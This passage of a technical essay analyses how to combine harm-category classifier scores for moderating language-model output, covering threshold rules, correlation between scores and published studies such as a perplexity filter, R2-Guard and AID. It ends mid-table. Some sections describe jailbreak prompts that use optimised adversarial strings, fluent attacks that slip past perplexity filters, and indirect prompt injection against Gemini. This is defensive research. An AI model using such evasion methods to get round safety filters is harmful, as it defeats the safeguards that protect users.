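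Both methods have trouble with harm that raises one score or the other. The logarithm of exp(2*s*₁) + exp(2*s*₂) is not a weighted sum of the scores. Since the two scores are interchangeable in the example, logistic regression would give them equal weights even with unlimited data. It would then rank outputs exactly as the plain sum does and catch 18%, compared with 29% for the OR rule.

The scale of the scores also matters when they are added, unlike with separate thresholds. A score of 0.998 adds barely more to the sum than a score of 0.98, but it corresponds to odds about ten times as high. It usually makes more sense to convert each score to the logarithm of its odds before adding. If the scores are accurate probabilities of the same harm and are independent within each class, the sum of their log-odds equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, apart from a constant.

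*Boosted trees* do not assume a weighted sum. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to individual scores, and training adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. With enough trees, the model can approximate a diagonal line, the rounded corner of the exponential rule or a more complicated shape. It approximates a diagonal in small steps because each test uses only one score. Because the method is so flexible, it needs more labelled data to distinguish real patterns from accidents of the sample.

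A flexible classifier can get very close to the optimum if it is well trained and well calibrated. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) compares fitted classifiers with a likelihood ratio that is known exactly. The well-trained, well-calibrated version was almost indistinguishable from the exact ratio, while versions with poor training or calibration had visible defects.

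Another option is to estimate only one weight, however many scores there are. Liu, Liu and Halabi, in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy*, combine only the highest and lowest values, as max + λ × min. With two scores on a common scale, λ = 0 gives the OR rule with equal thresholds, λ = 1 gives the sum, and a very large λ approaches the AND rule. With thirteen categories, though, the lowest score would probably be of little use for detecting harm.

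### When a fitted score does worse

The Neyman-Pearson lemma assumes that *p*₁ and *p*₀ are known. A fitted joint score is not guaranteed to be optimal, and it can perform worse than one of the scores it combines.

Pepe, Cai and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Predictors for Classification using the Area Under the ROC Curve*, used logistic regression to combine pairs of blood proteins measured in 167 men with prostate cancer and 81 without. For some pairs, the combination separated the two groups less well than one of the proteins did alone, even on the data used to fit it. The regression had raised the probability of the observed labels, but its assumed form was wrong, so the ranking got worse. Choosing the weights to maximise the AUC avoided this problem on the data used for fitting, because giving all the weight to one protein was always an option.

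A small sample can be enough to learn two weights, at least when the assumed form is right and conditions are clean. In a simulation close to the running example, with harm raising both scores by 1, Pepe and colleagues fitted weights to 50 cases and 50 controls. The average AUC was 0.838 with either method, close to the best possible value of 0.841.

A small share of outliers in the training data can lower a joint score's recall. Meisner and colleagues simulated two markers and compared recall at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 800 training examples, logistic regression averaged 18.6% recall. When about 5% of the examples came from a different, more scattered distribution, the average fell to 11.8%. A version of logistic regression designed to resist outliers reached 14.4% on the same contaminated data, so some of the loss came from the fitting method.

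Meisner and colleagues also tried real data on diabetes, with 332 women for fitting and 200 for testing. They set each method's threshold to give a 10% false-alarm rate on the fitting group. On the test group, the rate was 18% for logistic regression and about 26% for their own method, which fits the weights to maximise recall directly. They suspected that the healthy women in the two groups differed. The false-alarm rate of separate thresholds can shift in the same way, but a joint score also depends on its weights remaining suitable.

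Those weights can work poorly when the kind of harm changes. In the running example, a developer fits a joint score to traffic in which harm raises both scores. If users then turn to harmful material that raises only one, the joint score's recall drops from 69% to 18%. Recall for the OR rule, which has no weights to fit, drops from 49% to 29%.

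## How does correlation between scores change detection?

The running example has so far assumed that the two scores are uncorrelated within each class. That is probably wrong for real category scores, especially when one network produces them all. Correlation within each class can make a second score nearly useless or extremely useful, depending on which scores are higher for harmful outputs. Correlating the scores across all outputs doesn't measure this within-class correlation.

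### Overall and within-class correlation

Suppose a classifier gives eight outputs these pairs of scores.

| | Scores (*s*₁, *s*₂) |
|---|---|
| Harmless | (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) |
| Harmful | (0.7, 0.7), (0.7, 0.9), (0.9, 0.7), (0.9, 0.9) |

Among the harmless outputs, *s*₂ is 0.1 half the time and 0.3 half the time whatever *s*₁ is, so *s*₁ does not help predict *s*₂. It does not help among the harmful outputs either, so the *within-class correlation* is zero. Across all eight outputs the correlation is 0.9, only because harmful outputs score higher on both than harmless ones.

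This overall correlation also depends on how common harm is. If a share *p* of outputs is harmful, and harm raises the two average scores by *a* and *b*, this difference in averages adds *p*(1 − *p*)*ab* to the covariance. In the small example, half the outputs are harmful and the correlation is 0.9. If only 1 in 1,000 were harmful, the correlation would fall to about 0.03, even with the same score distributions within each class.

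Neuroscientists make the same distinction when they study how groups of neurons encode what an animal sees. *Signal correlation* is the similarity of two neurons' average responses across stimuli, and *noise correlation* is the correlation between their fluctuations while the stimulus stays the same. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* describes removing noise correlation by shuffling each neuron's responses among repetitions of the same stimulus. A developer could do the same by shuffling *s*₂ among the harmless outputs and, separately, among the harmful ones. Each score would keep its distribution in each class, so any change in a joint score's recall would come from breaking the relationship between the scores within each class.

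Confusing overall correlation with within-class correlation can reverse a conclusion. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, simulated populations of 100,000 people, 20% of them ill, with two predictors of disease. When they fixed each predictor's weight in the risk model and raised the overall correlation from −0.2 to 0.4, the AUC rose from 0.639 to 0.676, but the higher correlation also pushed the two classes' averages further apart. When they fixed the averages in each class and raised the within-class correlation from −0.1 to 0.2, the AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.770. The second simulation is closer to the situation of a developer who knows how well each score performs alone and wants to know how well the two can perform together.

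### How far apart two correlated scores can push the classes

The formula uses the bell curves from the running example, but harm now raises *s*₁ by *a* and *s*₂ by *b*, and the two scores have correlation *r* within each class.

The trick is to split *s*₂ into a part that *s*₁ predicts and a remainder, *s*₂ − *r* × *s*₁. The remainder is uncorrelated with *s*₁ within each class and has a variance of 1 − *r*². Its average is 0 among harmless outputs and *b* − *ra* among harmful ones. *s*₁ and the remainder are therefore two independent measurements. For independent measurements, the best weighted sum has a squared separation equal to the sum of their individual squared separations, where separation means the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. So

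*d*² = *a*² + (*b* − *ra*)² / (1 − *r*²) = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²).

In the version on the right, *a*² and *b*² are what the scores would contribute if they were uncorrelated. When harm raises both scores and *r* is positive, the term −2*rab* removes the evidence they share. The denominator, 1 − *r*², is the share of one score's variance that the other can't predict. As it shrinks, less noise obscures any remaining difference between the classes.

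The version on the left shows what *s*₂ adds to *s*₁. It adds nothing when *b* = *ra*, because *s*₂ rises exactly as much as expected from the rise in *s*₁. Otherwise it always adds something, provided that the weights are right.

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold on the best joint score is 2.326 standard deviations above the harmless average. Recall is then Φ(*d* − 2.326), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The table gives recall for three pairs of harmful averages.

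| Within-class correlation | Averages 2 and 2 | Averages 2 and 1 | Averages 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 95% | 77% | 49% |
| 0 | 69% | 46% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 37% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 65% | 99% |

When harm raises both scores by 2, the formula simplifies to *d*² = 8/(1 + *r*). Recall falls from 69% at zero correlation to 49% at a correlation of 0.5 and 39% at 0.9, barely more than the 37% that *s*₁ catches alone. When the scores are correlated, harmless outputs that score high on *s*₁ also tend to score high on *s*₂, so the second score mostly repeats the first, including its mistakes.

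Negative correlation has the opposite effect, because when one score is high by accident, the other tends to be low, so the errors cancel in the sum. In *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013) proved that negative correlation helps when predictors follow a bell curve and both point towards disease, and that zero correlation is often worse than some nonzero correlation. However, detectors of the same harm seem unlikely to be negatively correlated.

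As correlation increases, recall in the middle column falls and then rises. At a correlation of 0.5, *b* = *ra* and *s*₂ adds nothing to *s*₁, even though it is a fair detector by itself. At 0.9, recall is 65%, well above the 46% for uncorrelated scores.

### Why a useless score can help

When harm doesn't affect *s*₂, recall rises from 37% to 49% and then to 99% as the correlation grows. *s*₂ helps because it measures something harmless that also raises *s*₁.

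Suppose *s*₁ scores threats and *s*₂ scores profanity. Swearing raises both scores, but real threats contain no more swearing than other outputs do. The profanity score alone can't detect threats, but it shows how much of a high threat score is due to swearing, and a joint score can subtract that part.

The best weights are proportional to *a* − *rb* for *s*₁ and *b* − *ra* for *s*₂, so the weight on *s*₂ is negative whenever *b* is less than *ra*. With averages of 2 and 0 and a correlation of 0.9, the best joint score is *s*₁ − 0.9 × *s*₂ and its threshold is 1.01. An output at (3, 2.5) passes, with a joint score of 0.75, while one at (1.5, 0) gets a flag. A threshold on *s*₁ alone would make the opposite decision both times. (More swearing can therefore get a threat passed, which is awkward as policy even if the statistics are right.)

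*When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance* (Bansal and Pepe, 2011) gives a medical example. A measurement *X* may be the sum of an excellent marker *W*, which nobody can measure directly, and a component *Y* that is unrelated to the disease. *Y* is useless alone, but subtracting it from *X* leaves *W*. For example, *X* could be a patient's current level of some protein and *Y* that patient's level years earlier. The earlier level may be unrelated to the disease even when the change since then is a strong sign of it.

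Two scores can detect harm well together even if each is weak alone. If harm raises *s*₁ by 0.2 and lowers *s*₂ by 0.2, each score used alone catches under 2% of harmful outputs. But if their within-class correlation is 0.99, *d*² is 8 and the pair catches 69%, as many as the two good, uncorrelated scores. Hamilton's *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant* gives a more extreme example from regression, in which two variables that are each almost uncorrelated with an outcome together predict it perfectly.

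I do not expect gains like these from real moderation scores, because the gains depend on a strong correlation that stays the same after the developer fits the weights. If the correlation in the profanity example dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 in both classes, the rule, with its threshold still at 1.01, would wrongly flag about 14% of harmless outputs instead of 1%. If the correlation dropped to zero, the same weights would catch only 20% of harmful outputs even with the threshold reset to give 1% false alarms, compared with 37% for *s*₁ alone.

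Errors in the assumed correlations matter less when the correlations are weak. Kundu and colleagues tested risk models on simulated populations that differed only in their within-class correlations, which ranged from −0.2 to 0.4. Using a model from the wrong population lowered AUC by at most 0.014. However, AUC doesn't capture a jump in false alarms like the one in the profanity example.

### What correlation does to separate thresholds

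The OR rule can't subtract anything, so it gets none of these benefits. When harm doesn't affect *s*₂, the rule's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is 29% for uncorrelated scores and 32% at a correlation of 0.9. At that higher correlation, the best joint score has 99% recall.

When harm raises both scores and both thresholds stay at 2.57, positive correlation lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate of the OR rule. The total false-alarm rate falls from 1% when the scores are uncorrelated to about 0.95% at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.75% at 0.9, because the two scores more often raise false alarms on the same outputs. They also flag more of the same harmful outputs, so the second score adds fewer detections. One score catches 28% of harmful outputs, and the other adds 20 percentage points when the scores are uncorrelated, 14 at a correlation of 0.5 and 6 at 0.9.

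The developer can lower the thresholds until false alarms return to 1%, but this recovers only part of the loss. The AND rule's thresholds must be raised instead, because harmless outputs now reach both of them more often. At a correlation of 0.5, its old thresholds of 1.28 would wrongly flag 3.2% of harmless outputs. In the next table, every rule is reset to 1% false alarms, and harm raises both scores by 2.

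| Within-class correlation | Best joint score | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 58% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 45% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 39% | 38% |

As the correlation between scores rises, the joint score's lead over the OR rule shrinks from 20 points to 6 and then to about 1. The first table in this section shows that the benefit of adding a second score falls in the same way, which leaves little for a more sophisticated rule to gain. The choice of rule therefore hardly matters for two detectors of the same harm whose scores are strongly correlated.

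### When the correlation differs between classes

The formula assumes that the scores are equally correlated in both classes. They might plausibly be more strongly correlated in the harmful class, because harmful outputs range from mild to extreme, and an extreme one is likely to score higher on everything. Bansal and Pepe describe the same pattern in medicine, where two markers can rise together as a disease becomes more extensive.

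Correlation between two scores affects detection by their plain sum much more when it occurs among harmless outputs than among harmful ones. Suppose harm raises both scores by 2. If the correlation is 0.5 only among harmful outputs, the sum's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate drops from 69% to 66%. If it is 0.5 only among harmless outputs, recall drops to 49%, the same as when both classes have it. Correlation among harmless outputs makes their sums more variable, so the threshold has to rise from 3.29 to 4.03 to keep false alarms at 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on harmful outputs, so correlation among them only spreads out their sums.

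But the sum is no longer the best rule, because the way the scores move together is now evidence too. If harmless outputs have a correlation of 0 and harmful ones have a correlation of *r*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gains a new term,

(*r* × *s*₁*s*₂ − *r*²(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2) / (1 − *r*²).

For positive *r*, the product raises the joint score when *s*₁ and *s*₂ are both high or both low, while the squares lower it when either score is far from zero, unless the product offsets them. The boundary between flagged and passed outputs becomes a curve. A very high *s*₁ may not be enough to flag an output if *s*₂ is low, because that combination would be unusual for a harmful output.

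A difference in correlation can help detection even when each score has the same bell curve in both classes. In that case, thresholding either score at a 1% false-alarm rate catches 1% of harmful outputs, no better than flagging at random. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9 among harmful outputs and 0 among harmless ones, the best joint rule catches about 10% at the same false-alarm rate. The rule would have to flag outputs at both (2, 2) and (−2, −2), because each is 15 times as probable among harmful outputs as among harmless ones.

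*Neural population coding* describes a similar proposal from neuroscience, that changes in the correlation between visual neurons carry information about whether they are responding to the same object or to separate ones.

When average scores also differ between the classes, a difference in correlation between the classes can improve detection considerably. Bansal and Pepe start with a marker that has an AUC of 0.7 and catches 18.3% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate, roughly the performance of an early blood test for ovarian cancer. Adding an equally good, uncorrelated marker raises detection to 27.6%. If the two markers instead have a correlation of 0.8 among cases and 0 among controls, the best combination catches 40.0%.

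A weighted sum can't represent the curved boundary. Bansal and Pepe found that an ordinary logistic regression did about as well as the best rule when the correlation among cases was below 0.5 and the second marker was at least modestly useful. It did relatively poorly at higher correlations. When the second marker was useless on its own, the regression did worse than using the first marker alone. Adding the product of the two markers often helped significantly, but the regression still fell short of the best rule when the correlation among cases was high.

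### The best pair need not contain the best scores

Picking scores by their individual performance is therefore risky. Suppose harm raises *s*₁ and *s*₂ by 2 but does not change *s*₃, and *s*₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others. Together, the two best single scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, catch 39%, while *s*₁ and *s*₃ catch 99%, even though *s*₃ is useless on its own.

The best individual scores may not form the best combination, even without correlation. In 1974 Thomas Cover gave an example with two yes-or-no experiments. The first makes fewer errors when each is run once, but two independent runs of the second make fewer errors than any pair that includes the first. He credits Elashoff and Toussaint with similar earlier examples.

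A made-up case with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs shows how this can happen. Detector A classifies 90% of each class correctly, so its error rate is 10%. Detector B never flags a harmless output and catches 76% of harmful ones, so its error rate is 12%. Combining two independent A-type detectors leaves the error rate at 10%, because when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Combining an A with an independent B lowers it to 6.2%. Combining two independent B-type detectors lowers it to 2.9%, because a flag from either is always correct and only 5.8% of harmful outputs get past both.

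Testing every pair, the obvious remedy, can backfire when there is little data. Bansal and Pepe took random sets of 100 antibody measurements from a colon-cancer study and used 70 people to choose pairs. Searching all pairs gave a better top pair than searching only among the ten best single markers in just 22% of repetitions, presumably because with more candidates, more looked good by chance. The figure rose to 89% when they made the dataset 50 times as large, but they did this by copying the same people and adding slight noise. Near-copies of the training data must therefore have ended up in the test data, so the 89% is weak evidence.

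### Do the lessons hold for real scores?

Biometrics provides a fairly direct test, because many systems that check a person's claimed identity also combine scores from several detectors. Poh and Bengio (2005), in *How Do Correlation and Variance of Base-Experts Affect Fusion*, averaged the scores of face and voice recognition systems in 70 pairings. They note that an earlier analysis of AND and OR rules in biometrics assumed the systems were uncorrelated.

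Only about a quarter of the score distributions in Poh and Bengio's 1,186 experiments passed a statistical test for a bell curve. Yet error rates calculated by assuming bell curves had a correlation of 0.957 with the actual error rates, and put two experiments in the right order 89% of the time. This accuracy may not carry over to a 1% false-alarm rate. Poh and Bengio measured errors at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, whereas a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the far tail of the harmless scores, where departures from a bell curve tend to matter more.

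The assumption that correlations are equal among genuine users and impostors was also reasonably accurate. Pairs of systems whose scores were strongly correlated among genuine users usually had strongly correlated scores among impostors too. Scores were highly correlated between two face systems or two voice systems, but nearly uncorrelated between a face system and a voice system.

Correlation alone predicted the combined error rate poorly, with a coefficient of 0.38, because the quality of the individual systems also mattered. According to Poh and Bengio's analysis, averaging in a weaker, uncorrelated system helps only if its variance is less than three times that of the better system, once both are scaled to have the same gap between class averages. Positive correlation lowers that limit.

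Poh and Bengio's conclusion that positive correlation hurts applies to averaging, which gives both scores the same positive weight and so can't subtract a harmless background. The 99% recall above comes from a weighted sum that can. With mean scores of 2 and 0, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers the plain sum's recall from 18% to 10% but raises the best weighted sum's from 37% to 99%.

*The Sign Rule and Beyond* (Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown, 2014), a paper on neural coding, measures how well a weighted sum of neural responses can separate two similar stimuli. The measure uses only averages and covariances, as *d*² does, so it applies even when the responses don't follow a bell curve. The paper proves that noise correlation helps, compared with independent noise, if it has the opposite sign to the signal correlation for every pair of neurons. If the signs are the same, weak correlation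 hurts, but stronger correlation can help. The middle column of the recall table follows this pattern. For two scores that both rise with harm, the warning about weak positive correlation therefore doesn't depend on bell curves, although the exact recall figures do.

Matching signs seem to be common in practice. In recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding* reports them in 361 of 406 pairs of recording channels in one animal and 179 of 190 in the other, early in training. Medical data also suggest that positive correlation reduces the benefit of adding a score. In a simulation closely matched to heart-disease data on about 8,500 people, *Microsimulation model to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* found that a new marker raised the AUC by 0.003 to 0.051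 if it was uncorrelated with the existing risk factors, by 0.002 to 0.024 if positively correlated, and by 0.026 to 0.101 if negatively correlated.

With many scores, even a weak correlation is costly. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* explains that when signal and noise correlations have the same sign, the information in a growing group of neurons soon levels off. The formula for *n* equally good scores, each raised by *a* and with a correlation of *r* between every pair, shows why:

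*d*² = *na*² / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*d*² can't exceed *a*²/*r*, however large *n* becomes. If detectors have a correlation of 0.1, no number of them can do better than ten independent ones. When harm raises each score by 1, ten independent detectors catch 80% of harmful outputs at a 1% false-alarm rate, while ten detectors with a correlation of 0.1 catch 49%.

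## Do joint scores over harm categories catch more in experiments?

In published experiments, a joint score usually ranks harmful text better than the highest single score does. The gain is often small, and one of the largest gains seems to come mostly from labelled data that only the joint score could use. The studies tend to report AUC or AUPRC, which don't show how much a rule would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

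### Perplexity and prompt length

An early example combines two features, neither of which is a harm category. By 2023 researchers had shown that a program could search for strings of odd-looking text that made language models comply with harmful requests. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tried to detect prompts containing these strings by their *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *t* tokens (words or pieces of words),

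perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × the sum of log *p* over all the tokens),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

The data consisted of 1,407 machine-made attack prompts, 79 attack prompts written by people, and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, particularly short prompts containing code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English.

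Prompt length helps separate attacks from harmless prompts with high perplexity. The attacks were long because each consisted of a full request plus the added string, while many of the harmless prompts with enormous perplexity were very short. Perplexity depends on an average over tokens, so a single strange word can distort it in a three-token prompt. Length therefore has a similar role to the profanity score in the earlier threat example, since it helps identify when high perplexity probably has an innocent explanation.

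Alon and Kamfonas trained boosted trees on perplexity and length, then compared them with thresholds on perplexity alone. They measured performance with F2, a variant of F1 in which one missed attack counts as much as four false alarms. The two-feature classifier scored 94.2% on the test data, and the best single threshold scored 87.2%. F2 alone doesn't show which errors account for the difference, but the published scores and counts are detailed enough to estimate the numbers of errors.

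| Rule | F2 | Machine-made attacks caught, of 359 | False alarms, of about 26,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | Nearly all | About 260 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | About 334 | About 50 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 355 | About 1 |

Perplexity alone caught nearly all the machine-made attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding length removed almost all the false alarms and kept recall about the same.

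The classifier missed all 23 hand-written attacks in the test set. Their perplexity was as low as that of ordinary prompts, so neither feature distinguished them. The classifier's success on machine-made attacks may also depend partly on the program that generated them. Alon and Kamfonas ran the program with its default settings, and every search started from the same string of 20 exclamation marks, which probably made the attacks more similar in length than a determined attacker's would be.

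Attackers can also adapt to a filter. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind tested defences for Gemini 1.5 against instructions hidden in material the model retrieves, such as an email. The baseline defences included a perplexity filter. Many defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed after small changes to the attack. This finding applies to defences in general, not to perplexity filters in particular.

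Newer attack programs write fluent text, so the perplexity of a whole attack prompt can match that of an ordinary one. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) instead track how unpredictable each successive token is. They use a cumulative-sum chart, a relative of the factory control charts described earlier, which responds to a sustained rise in unpredictability but ignores isolated spikes.

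### Rules that connect the categories

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) tested a joint score over actual harm categories. Existing classifiers first give a text a probability for each category, plus an initial probability that it is unsafe. R2-Guard then adjusts these probabilities using hand-written logical rules. A *direct rule* links a category to the verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". An *indirect rule* links two categories, as in "self-harm/instructions implies self-harm". Each rule is weighted by how strongly it should count.

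To apply the rules, R2-Guard considers every possible combination of true and false for the categories and the verdict. It gives each combination a value in two steps:

1. It multiplies the classifiers' probabilities together, as though the categories and the verdict were independent.
2. It multiplies the result by exp(*w*) for every rule of weight *w* that the combination obeys.

The final probability of "unsafe" is the total value of the combinations in which the text is unsafe, divided by the total value of all combinations.

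Suppose there is one category with a probability of 0.7, the initial probability of "unsafe" is 0.4, and the rule "category implies unsafe" has a weight of 2. The only combination that breaks the rule is the one where the category applies but the text is safe.

| Category applies | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | Factor from the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.28 | 7.39 | 2.07 |
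| Yes | No | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| No | Yes | 0.12 | 7.39 | 0.89 |
| No | No | 0.18 | 7.39 | 1.33 |

The two unsafe combinations add up to 2.96 and all four to 4.71, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.4 to about 0.63.

The same calculation gives a short formula. If a category has probability *c* and its direct rule has weight *w*, the rule multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by

1 / (1 − *c*(1 − exp(−*w*))).

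In the example this factor is 2.53. If there are several categories and only direct rules, their factors multiply, so evidence accumulates across categories. Two categories at 0.5 would each have a factor of 1.76 and together raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.67, which is higher than with the single category at 0.7. A rule that uses only the highest score would rank the two texts in the opposite order.

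Indirect rules make the category scores more consistent. In OpenAI's scores, a subcategory can score higher than the category that contains it, as the war-film frame showed. If a text scored 0.7 for self-harm/instructions but only 0.3 for self-harm, a rule that the first implies the second, with a weight of 2, would change the scores to 0.48 and 0.52. This would give the direct rule for self-harm stronger evidence.

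The number of combinations doubles with every added category, so Kang and Li also built a faster version that groups related categories and processes one group at a time. It needed about 6% of the full version's reasoning time and had the same average AUPRC. In both versions, reasoning takes little time compared with running the classifiers.

### How much the rules helped

Kang and Li compared R2-Guard with simply taking the highest score from the same component models: OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard and ToxicChat-T5, a smaller toxicity classifier. Across six datasets, the average AUPRC was 0.869 for R2-Guard and 0.816 for the highest-score method.

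The peer-reviewed version, *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025), adds two more component models, Perspective and Aegis. Both averages rose, to 0.882 and 0.833, and the gap narrowed slightly. This version also shows what each kind of rule contributes.

| Dataset | Highest score | Direct rules only | Direct and indirect rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mod | 0.863 | 0.898 | 0.927 |
| ToxicChat | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.910 |
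| XSTest | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.916 |
| Overkill | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.933 |
| BeaverTails | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.825 |
| TwinSafety | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.780 |
| Average | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.882 |

Direct rules alone barely helped, and on three datasets they made the ranking slightly worse. Most of the gain came from adding the rules between categories. Nearly half of the gain came from TwinSafety, a dataset Kang and Li built themselves from pairs of safe and unsafe sentences with almost the same wording. On the other five datasets, the average gain was about 0.03.

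A smaller experiment in the same paper applied the rules to one classifier's category scores at a time, which is closer to the situation of a developer with only one classifier. With only OpenAI's categories, the rules raised AUPRC from 0.870 to 0.907, apparently on OpenAI's own moderation dataset. With only Llama Guard's, they raised it from 0.789 to 0.829, and with only Perspective's, from 0.778 to 0.788. So the rules can help without a second model, although the gain for Perspective was small.

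The highest score is a somewhat weak baseline. Taking the maximum across different models treats a 0.6 from Llama Guard as equivalent to a 0.6 from ToxicChat-T5, and there is no reason to expect that. Separate thresholds tuned for each score would avoid the problem, but Kang and Li didn't test them, nor did they test a plain average or a logistic regression on the scores. The highest score was barely better than Aegis alone, at 0.833 against 0.831. Another joint score, which approximates logical rules with arithmetic, reached only 0.835, so combining scores doesn't guarantee a gain.

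The label-free version of R2-Guard sets its weights to imitate an OR rule with a common threshold of 0.5. It generates random category scores, discards sets that contradict the nesting of the categories, and labels each remaining set unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5. It then chooses weights that reproduce those labels. R2-Guard can still rank texts differently from the OR rule, because its own rules determine how it combines scores below the threshold.

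The exact rule weights matter little. On the OpenAI dataset, setting every weight to 10 gave an AUPRC of 0.931, compared with 0.927 for the learned weights. Setting them to zero, which turns the rules off, gave 0.854. Kang and Li originally reported that learning from real labels was no better than learning from invented ones. In the later version, real labels further improved results on the two datasets that had training sets.

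When R2-Guard learned from real labels, it gave larger weights to categories that were more strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.80 between the weights and the category correlations. Kang and Li take this as a sign that the weights capture relationships between categories. That may be right, though categories can be strongly correlated overall without being strongly correlated within each class.

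### The robustness claim

Kang and Li also report that R2-Guard is much harder to evade. Across six kinds of attack, it detected 98.7% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 74.7% when using the highest category score. Each method flagged prompts that scored above 0.5. The figures come from AdvBench, which contains only harmful prompts, so a rule that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

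R2-Guard may well flag more text of every kind at that threshold, because a direct rule can only raise the probability of "unsafe". In the paper's example, a harmful text has category scores of 0.32, 0.42 and 0.45 and an initial "unsafe" probability of 0.48. The highest-score rule passes it at a threshold of 0.5, while R2-Guard raises the probability to 0.63 and flags it. R2-Guard would also flag a harmless text with the same scores. Even without an attack, R2-Guard flagged 100% of AdvBench and the highest-score rule flagged 88.3%, so the attacks don't account for all of the difference.

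Testing whether R2-Guard is more robust would require running both rules on harmless prompts as well, setting their thresholds to give equal false-alarm rates, and then measuring detection under attack. The published figures don't show how much of the 24-point lead would remain.

The robustness figures in the peer-reviewed version also match the preprint's to three decimal places, although the combined models now supposedly include Aegis. At the same threshold, the highest of the models' scores must flag at least as many prompts as any one model does. Yet the highest score detected 88.3% of the unaltered prompts, while the more permissive version of Aegis detected 89.5% alone. Under the six attacks, the averages were 74.7% for the highest score and 83.3% for that version of Aegis. Most likely, the robustness figures still describe the original three models. If so, this test lacks the fairest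 comparison for R2-Guard.

The lead was smaller against two attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request. R2-Guard detected about 58% and 37% of these prompts, compared with 56% and 28% for the highest score. Kang and Li point out that rewriting can make a request less harmful, so a lower detection rate is not always a failure. Their results list 83% for Aegis against the first attack, although they write that R2-Guard stayed well ahead of the other models.

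### Weights that depend on the text

A weighted sum normally uses the same weights for every output. In AID, by Wang and colleagues, the weights change with the text. The score is

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁(*x*)*s*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ(*x*)*s*ₖ(*x*),

where *x* is the text and the weights always add up to 1. AID calculates them from an *embedding*, a list of numbers in which a language model summarises the meaning of a sentence. The idea is that a tweet that looks like hate speech should rely on the hate detector and a threatening comment on the threat detector.

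In the main experiment, AID combined eight detectors, six for different kinds of toxic Wikipedia comments and two for hateful or offensive tweets. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 labelled sentences to fit the detectors' weights, which were chosen to widen the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe text and reduce the spread of scores within each group. They then tested AID on another 10,000 sentences.

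They also offer a theorem in support of the design. Suppose that harmful text comes from one of several sources and that *p*ₖ is the density of text from source *k*, with *p*₀ the density of safe text. If a developer knew the source, the best score would be log *p*ₖ(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*), by the likelihood-ratio argument. The source is unknown, so this best score is unknown too. The theorem states that its best estimate, meaning the one with the smallest expected squared error, is a weighted sum:

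*w*₁(*x*) log *p*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ(*x*) log *p*ₖ(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*).

Each weight is the probability that the text came from that source, assuming it is harmful.

The theorem proves that a weighted sum can be the best estimate in squared error. Wang and colleagues present this as showing that a weighted sum can achieve the best possible AUC, but the best estimate in squared error isn't always the best at separating harmful text from harmless. Suppose that, in the running example, harm raises one score or the other with equal chance. The theorem's formula then scores an output at (2.6, 0) higher than one at (2.4, 2.4), at 3.17 and 2.80. The likelihood ratio, which gives the best ranking, puts them in the opposite order, at 12.3 and 16.4.

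At (2.6, 0), the formula gives 99.5% of the weight to the first source, so the theoretical score is close to the highest score and therefore to an OR rule. Similarly, Wang and colleagues noticed in a simulation that AID behaved almost like two detectors with separate thresholds when two kinds of harm were far apart.

A second theorem shows that if two kinds of harm lie on opposite sides of safe text, a plain average of their scores can cancel the evidence and rank one kind no better than guessing. Weights that vary with the text avoid this. Taking the higher of the two scores would avoid it too, so the theorem is an argument against averaging but not against separate thresholds.

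### AID's results with weak and strong detectors

On text that was either toxic or offensive, AID's AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.74 for taking the highest score and 0.71 for taking the average. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spreads, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate would be about 37%, 8% and 6%, respectively. That would be a large gain, though AID would still only match a single score in the running example.

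The gain nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues used better detectors.

| Detectors | Text to detect | AID | Average | Highest score | Best single detector |
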